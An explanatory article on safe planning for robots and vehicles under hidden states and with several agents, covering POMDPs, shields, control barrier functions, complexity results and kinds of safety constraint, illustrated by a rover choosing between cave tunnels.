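# Safe planning when the state is hidden and several agents act

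## Background: safe planning, hidden states and several agents

Safe planning means choosing an agent's actions so that it reaches its goal without causing serious harm. The agent may be a robot, a car or an aircraft's collision-avoidance system. It acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Most methods assume a single agent that knows the full *state*, meaning everything about its surroundings that affects what happens next. Real agents rarely know that much. A drone may measure its position but not its speed, and two vehicles nearing the same junction may each see things that the other cannot. Researchers have therefore had to rebuild the standard methods for agents that have partial and differing information.

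### Planning when the agent can see the state

The usual starting point is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take given what the agent knows. In an MDP the agent knows the state, so a policy can be a table with one row per state.

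The running example comes from *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023). A rover has to cross a cave by one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers the higher reward but may be rocky, while tunnel B has no rocks. Driving over rocks damages the wheels, which counts as a cost of 10, and the rover's expected total cost must not exceed 5. If the rover could see the terrain, it would simply take A when A is clear and B otherwise.

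When the state is visible, there are three main ways to make a plan safe. One is a cost budget. A constrained MDP adds a cost function to the reward function, and the policy must maximize reward while keeping the expected discounted cost below a set limit (*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form). Such problems are fairly convenient to solve because they can be written as linear programs. Altman showed this in 1999, using the discounted share of time that the agent spends in each state-action pair as the variables (recounted in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026)). *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows how to recover the policy from these shares. For each state s the agent can reach, the probability of action a is the share for the pair (s, a) divided by the total share for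 s.

A *shield* removes unsafe actions while the system runs, before the agent can take them. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical version, in which the shield receives the current state and the action the agent has picked. The shield lets the action through if it is allowed in that state and otherwise substitutes one that is. An action is allowed if it leads only to safe states, which are those from which the agent can still avoid bad states. Although the shield checks only one step at a time, it guarantees that an agent starting in a safe state never reaches a bad one. It works for any agent, including a program that is still learning by trial and error, the case for which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) developed the method. However, somebody must supply at least an approximate model of when each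 action is unsafe.

For continuous motion, engineers often use a *control barrier function* instead. The underlying idea goes back to the 1940s, when the mathematician Nagumo worked out when a moving system stays inside a given set. In the modern definition, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues set out in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a function h of the state x is zero or positive exactly on the safe set, and at every state some control input must satisfy

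$$\dot{h}(x, u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where the left side is the rate at which h changes under input u, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In words, h may fall quickly while it is large, must fall more slowly as it nears zero, and may not fall at all once it gets there. Suppose that h is a rover's distance from a wall in metres and that α(h) is simply h per second. Two metres out, the rover may approach at up to two metres per second. At half a metre the limit is half a metre per second, and at the wall it is zero. A small optimisation, repeated at every instant, then finds the input that satisfies the inequality and differs least from what the ordinary controller would have done.

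All of these methods take the state as an input. The constrained policy is a lookup by state, the shield's list of allowed actions depends on the state, and the barrier condition needs the value of h at the current state and its rate of change. When the state is hidden, none of them can run unchanged. For example, *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (2026) describes a robot that measures only position but has a barrier condition that depends on velocity. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, point out that a recent family of methods for computing barrier functions automatically also assumes full information.

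### Why an estimate cannot simply replace the state

An obvious remedy is to estimate the state and apply the same method as if the estimate were the true state. Paudel and Borquez (2026) tried this in simulation in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*. Their safety filter uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to compute all the states from which a worst-case disturbance could force a collision, and overrides the ordinary controller at the edge of that set.

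In one test, a car heading for a goal behind an obstacle measured only its position, with noise that grew as it drove away from a beacon. It crashed in 93.4% of 2,000 runs without a filter, and in 61.3% with a filter that acted on the estimate. In another test, a four-rotor drone flew past an obstacle in an adverse wind, and the same kind of filter failed in 70.8% of runs. When Paudel and Borquez made the filter account for the uncertainty of the estimate, the car had no collisions, and the drone collided in either none or 1.55% of runs, depending on how cautious the setting was.

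They give two reasons for the failures. First, the true state may already be inside the unsafe set when the filter steps in, because the estimate lags behind or is otherwise wrong. Second, the error keeps changing as new measurements arrive, so a margin that covers it now may not cover it a second later. A fixed margin helps, and a large enough one also prevented every collision, but the car's filter then intervened in 49% of time steps instead of 29%. The crash rates don't predict how often real vehicles would crash, since the tests sent the car and the drone towards an obstacle on purpose. The gap between the filters does carry over, because they faced the same starting positions and the same noise.

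Some evidence also comes from hardware. In *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023) flew a small drone along a U-shaped corridor while varying the noise and frequency of its position measurements. The drone violated its safety specification when an ordinary barrier function was applied to the state estimate, but all 20 flights were collision-free when the barrier function also accounted for uncertainty.

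### Observations, histories and beliefs

To use uncertainty in this way, an agent needs an exact account of what it knows. An agent that cannot see the state receives *observations*, which are sensor reports that may be incomplete or wrong. Its *history* is the full list of its past actions and observations, which gets longer with every step. The *belief* condenses the history into a probability distribution over the possible states, given that history.

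A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is an MDP with these parts added. Ho and colleagues write it as the tuple

$$(S, A, O, T, R, Z, \gamma, b_0).$$

S, A, T, R and γ are as before. O is the set of possible observations, Z(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′, and b₀ is the belief at the start. After each step the agent brings its belief up to date by Bayes' rule:

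$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{Z(s', a_t, o_t)\,\sum_{s} T(s, a_t, s')\, b_t(s)}{\sum_{s''} Z(s'', a_t, o_t)\,\sum_{s} T(s, a_t, s'')\, b_t(s)}$$

The sum over s in the numerator is the predicted probability that the agent ends up in s′, given its old belief and its action. The factor Z weights that probability by how likely the new observation is in s′. The denominator only rescales the results so that they add up to one.

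In a POMDP, the policy maps beliefs to actions, rather than states to actions as in an MDP. Any POMDP can be recast as an MDP whose states are beliefs, as Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues explain in *ConstrainedZero* (2024). The cost budget, the shield and the barrier function can therefore still be used, with each taking the belief, or some summary of it, in place of the state. However, exact planning becomes far harder because there are infinitely many beliefs. Even with only two possible states, the probability of the first can be any number from 0 to 1, so a table with one row per belief would never end.

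The control theorist Karl Johan Åström described Markov decision processes with incomplete information in 1965, and researchers in operations research, the mathematical study of how to run complex operations, developed the idea further. Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Anthony Cassandra brought the model into AI in the 1990s, and their 1998 paper is still the usual reference.

### The rover's sensor

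In the cave, the rover has a sensor that reports the terrain of tunnel A correctly 80% of the time. The rover initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to rocks in the tunnel. The terrain does not change while the rover observes it, so only the observation changes the belief, not the prediction step of the update.

Suppose that the first reading is "clear". If the tunnel is rocky, the sensor gives that reading by mistake, with probability 0.2, so rocks get a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If the tunnel is clear, the reading is correct, and the weight is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Dividing by the total of 0.5 leaves a 20% probability of rocks. Each further "clear" reading divides the odds of rocks by four, because 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. The odds started out even, so after n independent "clear" readings

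$$P(\text{rocks}) = \frac{1}{1 + 4^n}.$$

| "Clear" readings | Probability of rocks | Expected cost of tunnel A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5 |
| 1 | 20% | 2 |
| 2 | 5.9% | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.04 |

If the first reading is "rocky" instead, the probability of rocks rises to 80% and the expected cost of tunnel A rises to 8, above the budget of 5. One "rocky" and one "clear" reading cancel out, returning the probability of rocks to 50%.

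The formula holds only if the readings are independent. If a film of dust on the lens spoils every reading in the same way, four "clear" readings provide no more information than one, and the rover computes 0.4% when the true figure is still 20%. An agent with a wrong model of its sensor can therefore become very confident from very little evidence.

The probability also never reaches zero. A belief's *belief support* is the set of states to which it gives a probability above zero. For the rover, this set contains both "rocky" and "clear" after any number of readings. Some safety methods use only the support. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) build shields this way in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. The advantage is that the designer needs to know only which transitions and observations are possible, not how likely they are. But a shield that allowed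 entry only when rocks were impossible would keep this rover out of tunnel A permanently.

### Several agents with different information

With more than one agent, there is no longer a single history from which to compute a belief. The standard model for agents that share a goal is the *decentralised POMDP*, or Dec-POMDP. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, define it in a form that, in the notation used so far, reads

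$$(I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{O_i\}, Z, \gamma, b_0).$$

I is the set of agents, and agent i has its own set of actions Aᵢ and set of observations Oᵢ. In each step the agents act at the same time, and their combined choices form the *joint action*. T and R depend on the joint action, and Z gives the probability of each combination of observations. The whole team shares one reward function, so the agents have no conflict of interest. But each agent has to choose by its own policy, from its own history of actions and observations.

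Two rovers are at the mouth of tunnel A, with no radio link between them. Each takes one sensor reading. One gets "clear" and puts the probability of rocks at 20%, while the other gets "rocky" and puts it at 80%. Their sensors are equally good, and both rovers have applied Bayes' rule correctly. If they could talk, their readings would cancel and they would agree on 50%. Without a link, neither can tell that they disagree. The rover with the "clear" reading can work out only that the other has a 32% chance of having seen "rocky" (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2).

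Now suppose that each tunnel is too narrow for two rovers, and that each rover follows a rule that makes sense for a single rover: enter A after a "clear" reading and B after a "rocky" one. Their readings agree 68% of the time, and when they do, both rovers drive into the same tunnel. A shield with access to the state and control of both rovers could forbid that joint action. Neither rover can prevent it alone, because each chooses only its own half of the joint action and cannot see what the other is about to do.

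## Why a hidden state makes safe planning harder

Even without a teammate, a rover with a noisy sensor has a much harder planning problem than one that can see the rocks. This is partly because it must remember its past readings, while an agent that sees the state can forget how it got there. If the rover's latest reading is "clear" and the three before it were also "clear", the probability of rocks is 0.4%. If the three before it were "rocky", the probability is 94%. The best action can therefore depend on the whole history. An agent with four actions and five possible observations can continue any history in 20 ways, which makes about ten trillion histories after ten steps.

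Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, contrast this "curse of history" with a "curse of dimensionality", which appears when a planner works with beliefs instead. A planner can round beliefs to a grid, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of states. If every probability must be a multiple of one tenth, two states allow 11 different beliefs, while 49 states allow about 52 billion.

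A hidden state also gives the agent a reason to take some actions just to learn. Taking a reading doesn't move the rover closer to the far side of the cave, and a rover that could see the terrain wouldn't need one. If the rover takes no reading and picks a tunnel by coin toss, it enters A half of the time, A is rocky in half of those cases, and the expected cost is 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5. If it takes one reading first and enters A only after "clear", it still enters A half of the time, but A is rocky in only 20% of those cases, so the expected cost falls to 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1. A planner therefore has to consider what the rover will know after each action as well as where it will be.

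### How hard the problem is in the worst case

Complexity theory measures difficulty by how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. The usual question for a planning problem is whether any policy earns an expected total reward of at least some number B. How hard this is to decide depends on how the problem is written down. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard convention, which gives the model as full tables of probabilities and rewards and counts a horizon of 1,000 steps as 1,000 symbols. If the horizon were written in digits, a million steps would take only seven, and a list of the agent's actions would be far longer than the problem itself. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000) gets the same effect by requiring the horizon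 to be shorter than the number of states.

| What the agent observes | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Is a reward of at least B possible? (finite or infinite horizon) | P-complete |
| Nothing | The same, finite horizon | NP-complete |
| Part of the state | The same, finite horizon | PSPACE-complete |
| Part of the state | The same, infinite horizon | Undecidable |
| Part of the state | Can the agent reach a goal and avoid unsafe states with probability 1? | EXPTIME-complete |
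| Part of the state | Can the probability of reaching a goal get arbitrarily close to 1? | Undecidable |

P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, and PSPACE is the class solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. A problem is complete for a class if it is in the class and is as hard as anything else in it. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved the first three results in 1987, in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*. If the numbers of states, actions and steps are all at most K, solving an MDP takes on the order of K⁴ operations, whereas the known exact algorithms for finite-horizon POMDPs take exponential time in the worst case. For a team whose members have different observations, the problem is NEXP-complete, which is harder still. Adding a cost budget can't make planning easier in general, because an ordinary POMDP is a constrained POMDP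 whose budget is too large to matter.

An agent with no observations has an easier planning problem than an agent with some, though it will usually do worse. Its plan is a single list of actions, short enough to write down and check, while an agent with a sensor needs a plan that branches on every reading.

In the blind case, planning is hard because one plan must work for every possible hidden state. For example, consider a logic puzzle made of many clauses, each requiring at least one of three variables to have a given value. The puzzle can be turned into a POMDP in which a hidden random draw picks one clause, the agent sets the variables one by one, and it receives a penalty if the chosen clause is false. Since the agent never learns which clause was picked, it can rule out a penalty only by satisfying every clause at once, so planning is at least as hard as solving the puzzle. If the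 agent has observations, chance can set some of the variables where the agent can see them, and the agent must respond well to every possible setting. That raises the difficulty from NP to PSPACE.

*On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) established that, with an infinite horizon, no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether the best achievable value reaches a given threshold B. This matters less when rewards are discounted, because a planner can approximate the best value as closely as it likes by solving a long enough finite problem. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, for example, everything after step 153 adds at most about a millionth to the total. Closer approximations will eventually settle the question unless the best value is exactly B. Without discounting, later rewards count as much as early ones, and even the approximate problem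 is undecidable.

Many safety requirements are undiscounted, since a collision on step 500 is as bad as one on step 5. *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives* (Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki, 2018) considers a robot that must pick up a cup with a probability above 0.8 while keeping the probability of a collision below 0.2. The paper limits the number of steps to make such problems solvable, which is reasonable for a robot with a limited battery.

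The problem is different when a requirement must hold with probability 1. A *reach-avoid requirement* asks the agent to reach a goal without ever entering an unsafe state. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) reports that deciding whether some policy can meet such a requirement with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete, so an algorithm can always find the answer, though it may need exponential time. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2013) explains why the question is decidable for safety. Any violation happens after a finite number of steps and with positive probability, so the planner can treat chance as an opponent who will do anything that is possible. The planner then needs to consider only the belief support, and a finite set of states has only finitely many supports.

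The certainty is essential. Suppose that exactly one of the two tunnels is rocky and the rover doesn't know which. If it keeps taking readings until those in favour of one tunnel lead by ten, its chance of picking the wrong tunnel is about one in a million. Waiting for a larger lead reduces that chance further, but never to zero, so the rover can get as close as it likes to succeeding with probability 1 but can't reach it. This is easy for a human to see with two tunnels, but Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024), in *Revelations*, point out that no algorithm can recognise all such cases, even among agents that observe nothing.

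### What worst-case results leave open

These results apply to classes of problems, so a designer can infer little from them about a particular POMDP. If PSPACE is larger than P, as is widely believed, every exact algorithm is slow on some POMDPs, but others are easy. The original rover's problem is easy because the rover's belief depends only on how many more "clear" than "rocky" readings it has had, so one whole number can replace the entire history. More generally, as Wang and colleagues note, the beliefs an agent can reach from its starting belief are usually a small part of all possible beliefs.

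The results rule out a general-purpose planner that is always both fast and exact. Accepting a slightly worse policy doesn't solve the problem in general. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several kinds of POMDP, a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely to guarantee a policy within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the best one. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that even after unlimited computation before launch, an agent with polynomial memory and computing time at run time most likely can't carry out an optimal policy in every case.

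A guarantee therefore requires some helpful structure in the problem, and a structure that helps with one question may not help with another. One such structure is a sensor that occasionally reveals the exact state. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) gives an exponential-time algorithm for computing the best probability of eventually observing a target state, a kind of question that is otherwise undecidable. Yet Bovy and colleagues prove that finite-horizon planning remains PSPACE-hard with such sensors. A finite run always has some chance of ending before the sensor reveals the state, and an exact algorithm has to plan for that case too.

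### The price of not seeing, in one gridworld

An agent that can't see the state needs more computing time, and it also does worse even when it plans well. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, using a simulated grid of seven by seven cells. The agent starts at the middle of the left edge and has to reach a goal on the opposite side. It earns a reward of 1 for every step spent at the goal and incurs a cost of 1 for every step spent in an unsafe cell. With a discount factor of 0.9, neither total can exceed 10. The limit on expected cost was about 0.692.

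In 30% of moves, a random action replaces the one the agent chose. The agent never observes its position and sees only one of five labels: "safe", "edge", "near-hazard", "unsafe" or "goal". The label is random 10% of the time.

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its position, respects the limit | 4.162 | 0.692 |
| Sees only labels, respects the limit | 3.426 | 0.684 |
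| Sees only labels, no limit | 3.898 | 1.302 |

Under the same limit, the agent earned a reward of 4.162 when it knew its position and 3.426, or 18% less, when it saw only labels. An agent would earn these rewards by arriving after a little over eight steps and about ten steps, respectively. Removing the limit recovered some of the reward for the agent that saw only labels but nearly doubled its cost, and it still earned less than the agent that knew its position earned within the limit. The safe policy for hidden positions was also more cautious. From some of the unsafe cells, it headed for the edge of the grid instead of using the central corridor.

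The figure of 4.162 is exact. The other two come from SARSOP, an approximate POMDP solver that tracks the full belief over all 49 cells, so the true loss may be slightly smaller than 18%. Many problems in a PSPACE-complete class are still manageable. In this case, the solver had at most 20 minutes for each version of the problem it tried. The policy that respects the limit is a mixture, which matters for safety. At the start of each run, the agent picks at random between a policy that keeps to the limit and one that breaks it, with odds chosen so that the average meets the limit.

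### Planning on the last few observations

Zaccaria and colleagues also propose a way to plan without tracking the full belief. The agent keeps only a window of its last l actions and the l + 1 observations around them. The planner treats each possible window as a state. It works out the rewards, costs and transitions using a belief computed from the window alone, as though the run had begun where the window begins. This gives an ordinary constrained MDP with a finite number of states, so the standard methods apply again.

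How much the agent loses by forgetting depends on *filter stability*. A filter is the rule that updates the belief after each action and observation, and it is stable if the influence of old beliefs fades. The exact assumption is that for some number κ between 0 and 1, any two beliefs b and b′ that go through the same action and observation end up at most 1 − κ times as far apart as they were before:

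$$\|b_{\text{new}} - b'_{\text{new}}\|_{TV} \le (1-\kappa)\,\|b - b'\|_{TV}$$

The distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. After l steps, the belief computed from the window is within (1 − κ)^l of the belief computed from the full history.

A small error in the belief affects the plan in two ways. It shifts the expected reward of the current step by at most 2(1 − κ)^l. It also shifts the probabilities of the next observation by at most the same amount in total, and each of those observations leads to a future worth at most 1/(1 − γ). Added together and discounted, these effects come to at most 2(1 − κ)^l/(1 − γ) per step. If Δ is the largest possible gap between the value of a policy in the window model and its true value, then Δ is at most this error plus γΔ for the steps that follow. Solving for Δ gives the bound

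$$\delta(l) = \frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The same bound holds for costs, so the planner can guarantee safety by solving the window model with a tighter budget. If the true budget is d, the tighter budget is d − δ(l). A policy's true cost exceeds its cost in the window model by at most δ(l), so any policy that meets the tighter budget also meets the true one.

The guarantee is expensive. The table shows the numbers for κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, with the gridworld's budget of 0.692, four actions and five observations. (The value of κ is only an example, since nobody has measured it for the gridworld.)

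| l | Error bound δ(l) | Tightened budget | Number of full windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5 | none left | 800,000 |
| 5 | 6.25 | none left | 16 million |
| 8 | 0.78 | none left | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |
| 9 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 2.6 × 10¹² |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 5.1 × 10¹³ |

An error of 6.25 is close to useless on a scale that ends at 10. Each further step of memory halves the error but multiplies the number of windows by 20, so the table of windows has trillions of rows before the error is small enough to leave any of the budget. The tightened budget must also stay above the lowest cost any policy can achieve, which was about 0.22 in the gridworld for windows with l = 3.

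In their experiments, Zaccaria and colleagues therefore used much shorter windows. Their algorithm penalises cost, raising the penalty whenever the current policy exceeds the cost limit and lowering it otherwise, while the policy shifts towards actions that score well under the current penalty. They ran it for 10,000 rounds with l from 0 to 4. With longer memory, the average reward rose from 1.599 at l = 0 to 3.329 at l = 4, and the average overrun of the cost limit fell from 0.682 to 0.237.

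But an overrun of 0.237 is about a third of the budget. Because κ was unknown, the main runs used the true budget without tightening it, so the safety guarantee did not apply to them. In extra runs with l = 3, tighter budgets lowered both the cost and the reward. The overruns are also averages over all the policies the algorithm went through. The theoretical bound covers only that average, so an individual policy, including the last one, may exceed the limit.

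### When old observations stay relevant

The filter stability assumption fails for the rover. If two beliefs put the probability of rocks at 94% and 80%, the same "clear" reading lowers them to 80% and 50%. The gap grows from 14 percentage points to 30, so no κ satisfies the assumption. This happens because rocks don't move, so a reading taken an hour ago is as informative as a new one. Filter stability is plausible when the state keeps changing at random, because old information then goes out of date. It fails for many hidden facts that stay fixed, such as a blocked tunnel or an error in the map, and safety can depend on exactly those facts. A window of four readings might still work well for the rover, but the bound no longer guarantees it.

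Dobson and colleagues put their condition on the sensor instead. A sensor is *ρ-decodable* if some rule correctly guesses the state from a single observation with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. The rover's sensor has ρ = 0.8, because the rover can use the rule of believing each reading. For any fixed ρ, they give an algorithm that finds a policy whose expected reward is within any chosen ε of the best. It runs in quasipolynomial time, where the exponent grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, so it is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential.

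The algorithm works because a long enough run of guesses almost surely contains a correct one. If L is around ln(1/q)/ρ, the chance that the last L guesses are all wrong is at most q. If the agent knew which guess was the latest correct one, it could discard everything before it and compute its belief exactly from there. Since it doesn't know, it keeps a probability for each of the L possibilities. This method doesn't require old information to become less relevant over time, so it also works when the rocks stay put.

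For the gridworld, however, the guarantee is impractical. Five labels can't uniquely identify 49 cells, so ρ can be at most 5/49, or about 0.1. Keeping q at 1% then requires an L of about 45, and the number of histories the algorithm may have to distinguish has more than 130 digits. A better sensor would reduce L, and a designer can often install one even when they can't change how the system moves. If each observation narrowed the agent's position to at most four cells, ρ would be at least 1/4 and L would fall to about 18, though there would still be far too many histories to list. A linear program finds the best ρ for any given sensor, so a designer can compare sensors before building one.

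## Writing down the safety requirement

The gridworld agent that saw only labels met its cost limit by picking at random between a policy that kept to the limit and one that broke it. Whether that counts as safe depends on what the designer meant by the limit, because a policy can satisfy one kind of safety requirement and badly fail another. A requirement can limit the average cost over many runs, the chance that anything goes wrong during a run, or how bad the worst runs are, or it can demand certainty that nothing goes wrong.

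### Limits on average cost and on the chance of failure

The most common requirement is a budget on expected cost. For a POMDP it reads

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, C(s_t,a_t)\,\middle|\, b_0\right] \le \hat{c},$$

where C is the cost function and ĉ is the budget. The average covers everything uncertain: the hidden state, chance events, sensor errors and any random choices the policy makes.

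A budget of 5 permits a policy with a cost of 5 on every run, but also one with a cost of 500 on one run in a hundred and zero on the rest. Discounting loosens the budget further. With γ = 0.9, hitting rocks immediately adds 10 to the rover's discounted cost, but hitting them 50 steps later adds only about 0.05.

A *chance constraint* limits the probability that a failure ever happens during a run. If U is the set of unsafe states and Δ the highest acceptable probability, the requirement is

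$$P_\pi(s_t \in U \text{ for some } t \mid b_0) \le \Delta.$$

Moss and colleagues note that people in aviation and finance often already state their requirements as failure probabilities, so they can set Δ directly. But a chance constraint doesn't distinguish between mild and severe failures. A run that enters an unsafe state for one step counts the same as a run that stays there.

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, limit the probability that the total cost of a run exceeds a threshold. They explain why this is harder to plan for than an expected cost. Expected costs add up from step to step, which makes linear programming possible, whereas the probability of a high total depends on how costs combine within a run. Two runs that cost 0 and 10 have the same average as two runs that cost 5 each, but only the first pair includes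 a run that costs more than 6.

A designer can also limit the risk at each step separately:

$$P_\pi(s_t \in U \mid b_0) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } t.$$

This permits a lot of risk over a long run. If failures at different steps are independent, ten steps at 1% each give a total risk of 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%, and a hundred steps give 63%. Moss and colleagues do the same calculation one step at a time. If p is the risk now and p′ the risk from the next step onwards, the combined risk is p + (1 − p)p′, so two steps at 1% give 1.99%.

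If failures aren't independent, the exact figure changes, but it still can't exceed 10%. By Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities, and ten steps at 1% sum to 10%. A designer who wants at most a 1% chance of failure over ten steps can therefore allow 0.1% per step.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show how the same inequality connects chance constraints to budgets. If each unsafe step costs 1 and costs are not discounted, the expected total cost is at least the probability of failure, so a budget of Δ guarantees the chance constraint. But this budget can be much too cautious. If 1% of runs enter an unsafe area and stay there for ten steps, the expected cost is 0.1, ten times the probability of failure. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in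 *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also note that a suitable budget can imply a chance constraint without being equivalent to it.

### Limits on tail risk

The usual measure of tail risk is *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which is the average of the worst outcomes. For a cost X and a fraction α, the definition is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_{w}\left\{ w + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X-w,\,0)\big]\right\}.$$

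The best w is the cost at which the worst fraction α of outcomes begins, and the second term adds the average amount by which those outcomes exceed w. Suppose the rover enters tunnel A after one "clear" reading and has a 20% chance of incurring a cost of 10 and otherwise incurs none. Its expected cost is 2, but the average cost is 4 over the worst half of outcomes and 10 over the worst fifth. With α = 1, a limit on CVaR is a limit on the expected cost, and smaller values of α make it stricter.

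*Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) proves that a tail limit can also guarantee a chance constraint. Let M be the smallest safety margin during a run, which is negative if the system ever becomes unsafe. If CVaR_α(−M) ≤ 0, then the run is safe with probability at least 1 − α. This is because the worst fraction α of runs has an average margin of zero or more, so the mildest of those runs must be safe, and all the remaining runs have margins at least as large. The reverse doesn't hold, because a chance constraint ignores how severe the failures are.

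Enwerem and colleagues tested their controller in a simulation where a robot arm had to insert an object into a partly filled slot whose position it knew only roughly. The controller succeeded in 82% of trials, with no contact violations. A controller with a chance constraint succeeded in 50% of trials and a risk-neutral setting in 55%, and both pressed against the surroundings. The chance-constrained controller used a single estimate of the slot's position, so its lower success rate doesn't show that chance constraints are worse in general. The proof covers only an exact solution, while the simulated controller approximated one by sampling.

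With a hidden state, a designer must also decide which uncertainty to apply CVaR to. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) compares three possibilities. Applying CVaR to the total cost of the run is the most direct, but the planner then has to track the whole distribution of that total. Applying it to the next belief protects against unfavorable observations, but the planner still averages the immediate cost over the agent's possible current states. The error bounds also grow by a factor of 1/α per step, which for α = 0.1 means a factor of 10,000 after four steps.

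Pariente and Indelman instead apply CVaR to the current hidden state. The cost at each step is the average over the worst fraction α of the belief. With α = 0.2, the cost of tunnel A is 10 after one "clear" reading and 2.9 after two, instead of 2 and 0.59. Only the cost calculation changes, so the method can reuse existing planners. But it still averages over future readings, so a good reading can offset a bad one.

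### Requirements that must hold for certain

A reach-avoid requirement with no accepted risk has the form

$$P_\pi(s_t \in G \text{ for some } t, \text{ and } s_t \notin U \text{ for all } t \mid b_0) = 1,$$

where G is the set of goal states. If rocks count as unsafe, the rover can meet this requirement only by taking tunnel B, since no number of "clear" readings rules out rocks in A.

A less extreme option is to allow some damage but guarantee that the total stays under a cap. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates this with an agent that can go left, which earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the run. If total damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times. If only the expected total must not exceed 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies earn 5 on average,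 but the second causes more than ten units of damage in 13% of runs.

If certainty is required, there may be no policy that achieves it. If tunnel B had a one-in-a-million chance of a rockfall, no plan would meet the rover's reach-avoid requirement. The requirement would then give the planner no reason to prefer B to A, even though B would be safer.

### How the rover can meet its budget by driving into rocks

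A designer who writes a budget of 5 probably expects the rover to avoid tunnel A whenever the tunnel's expected cost is above 5. Ho and colleagues show that the optimal policy can send the rover into tunnel A even then.

At the start, the expected cost of tunnel A exactly equals the budget. The rover approaches and takes one reading, which is equally likely to lower that cost to 2 ("clear") or raise it to 8 ("rocky"). Tunnel B remains available either way. The optimal policy enters A in both cases, because A offers the higher reward and the average cost is still within the budget:

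$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 8 = 5.$$

So in half of all runs, the rover accepts an expected cost of 8 even though it could have stayed within 5. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction".

A better solver wouldn't help, because the policy is a correct answer to the problem as stated. The budget is a single inequality about the initial belief b₀, and always entering A satisfies it. A policy that avoided A after a "rocky" reading would collect less reward, so it would not be optimal. Banning random choices wouldn't help either, since always entering A involves none. A chance constraint that applies only at the start has the same flaw. If the rover may hit rocks in at most half of its runs, it can still enter A every time, with a risk of 20% after "clear" and 80% after "rocky".

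Replanning stops the rover from entering A after a "rocky" reading, but it creates a different problem, which Ho and colleagues demonstrate with a simplified version of the cave. The rover can take B immediately, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 5, or approach A and decide after a reading. Going through A is worth 12, so the optimal plan is to approach A and enter it whatever the reading. If the rover then sees "rocky" and plans again with its unspent budget of 5, it rejects A, contradicting the original plan. By then it can no longer earn the 10 from B.

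In simulation, a rover that replanned at every step earned 6.12 on average, well below the 10 it could have earned by taking B at the start. (The simulated sensor was right 85% of the time, which changes the costs of 2 and 8 to 1.5 and 8.5 but leaves the average at 5.) Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, find the same mismatch in several existing planners, which enforce the budget only from the start of each plan and do not account for the robot enforcing it again when it next replans.

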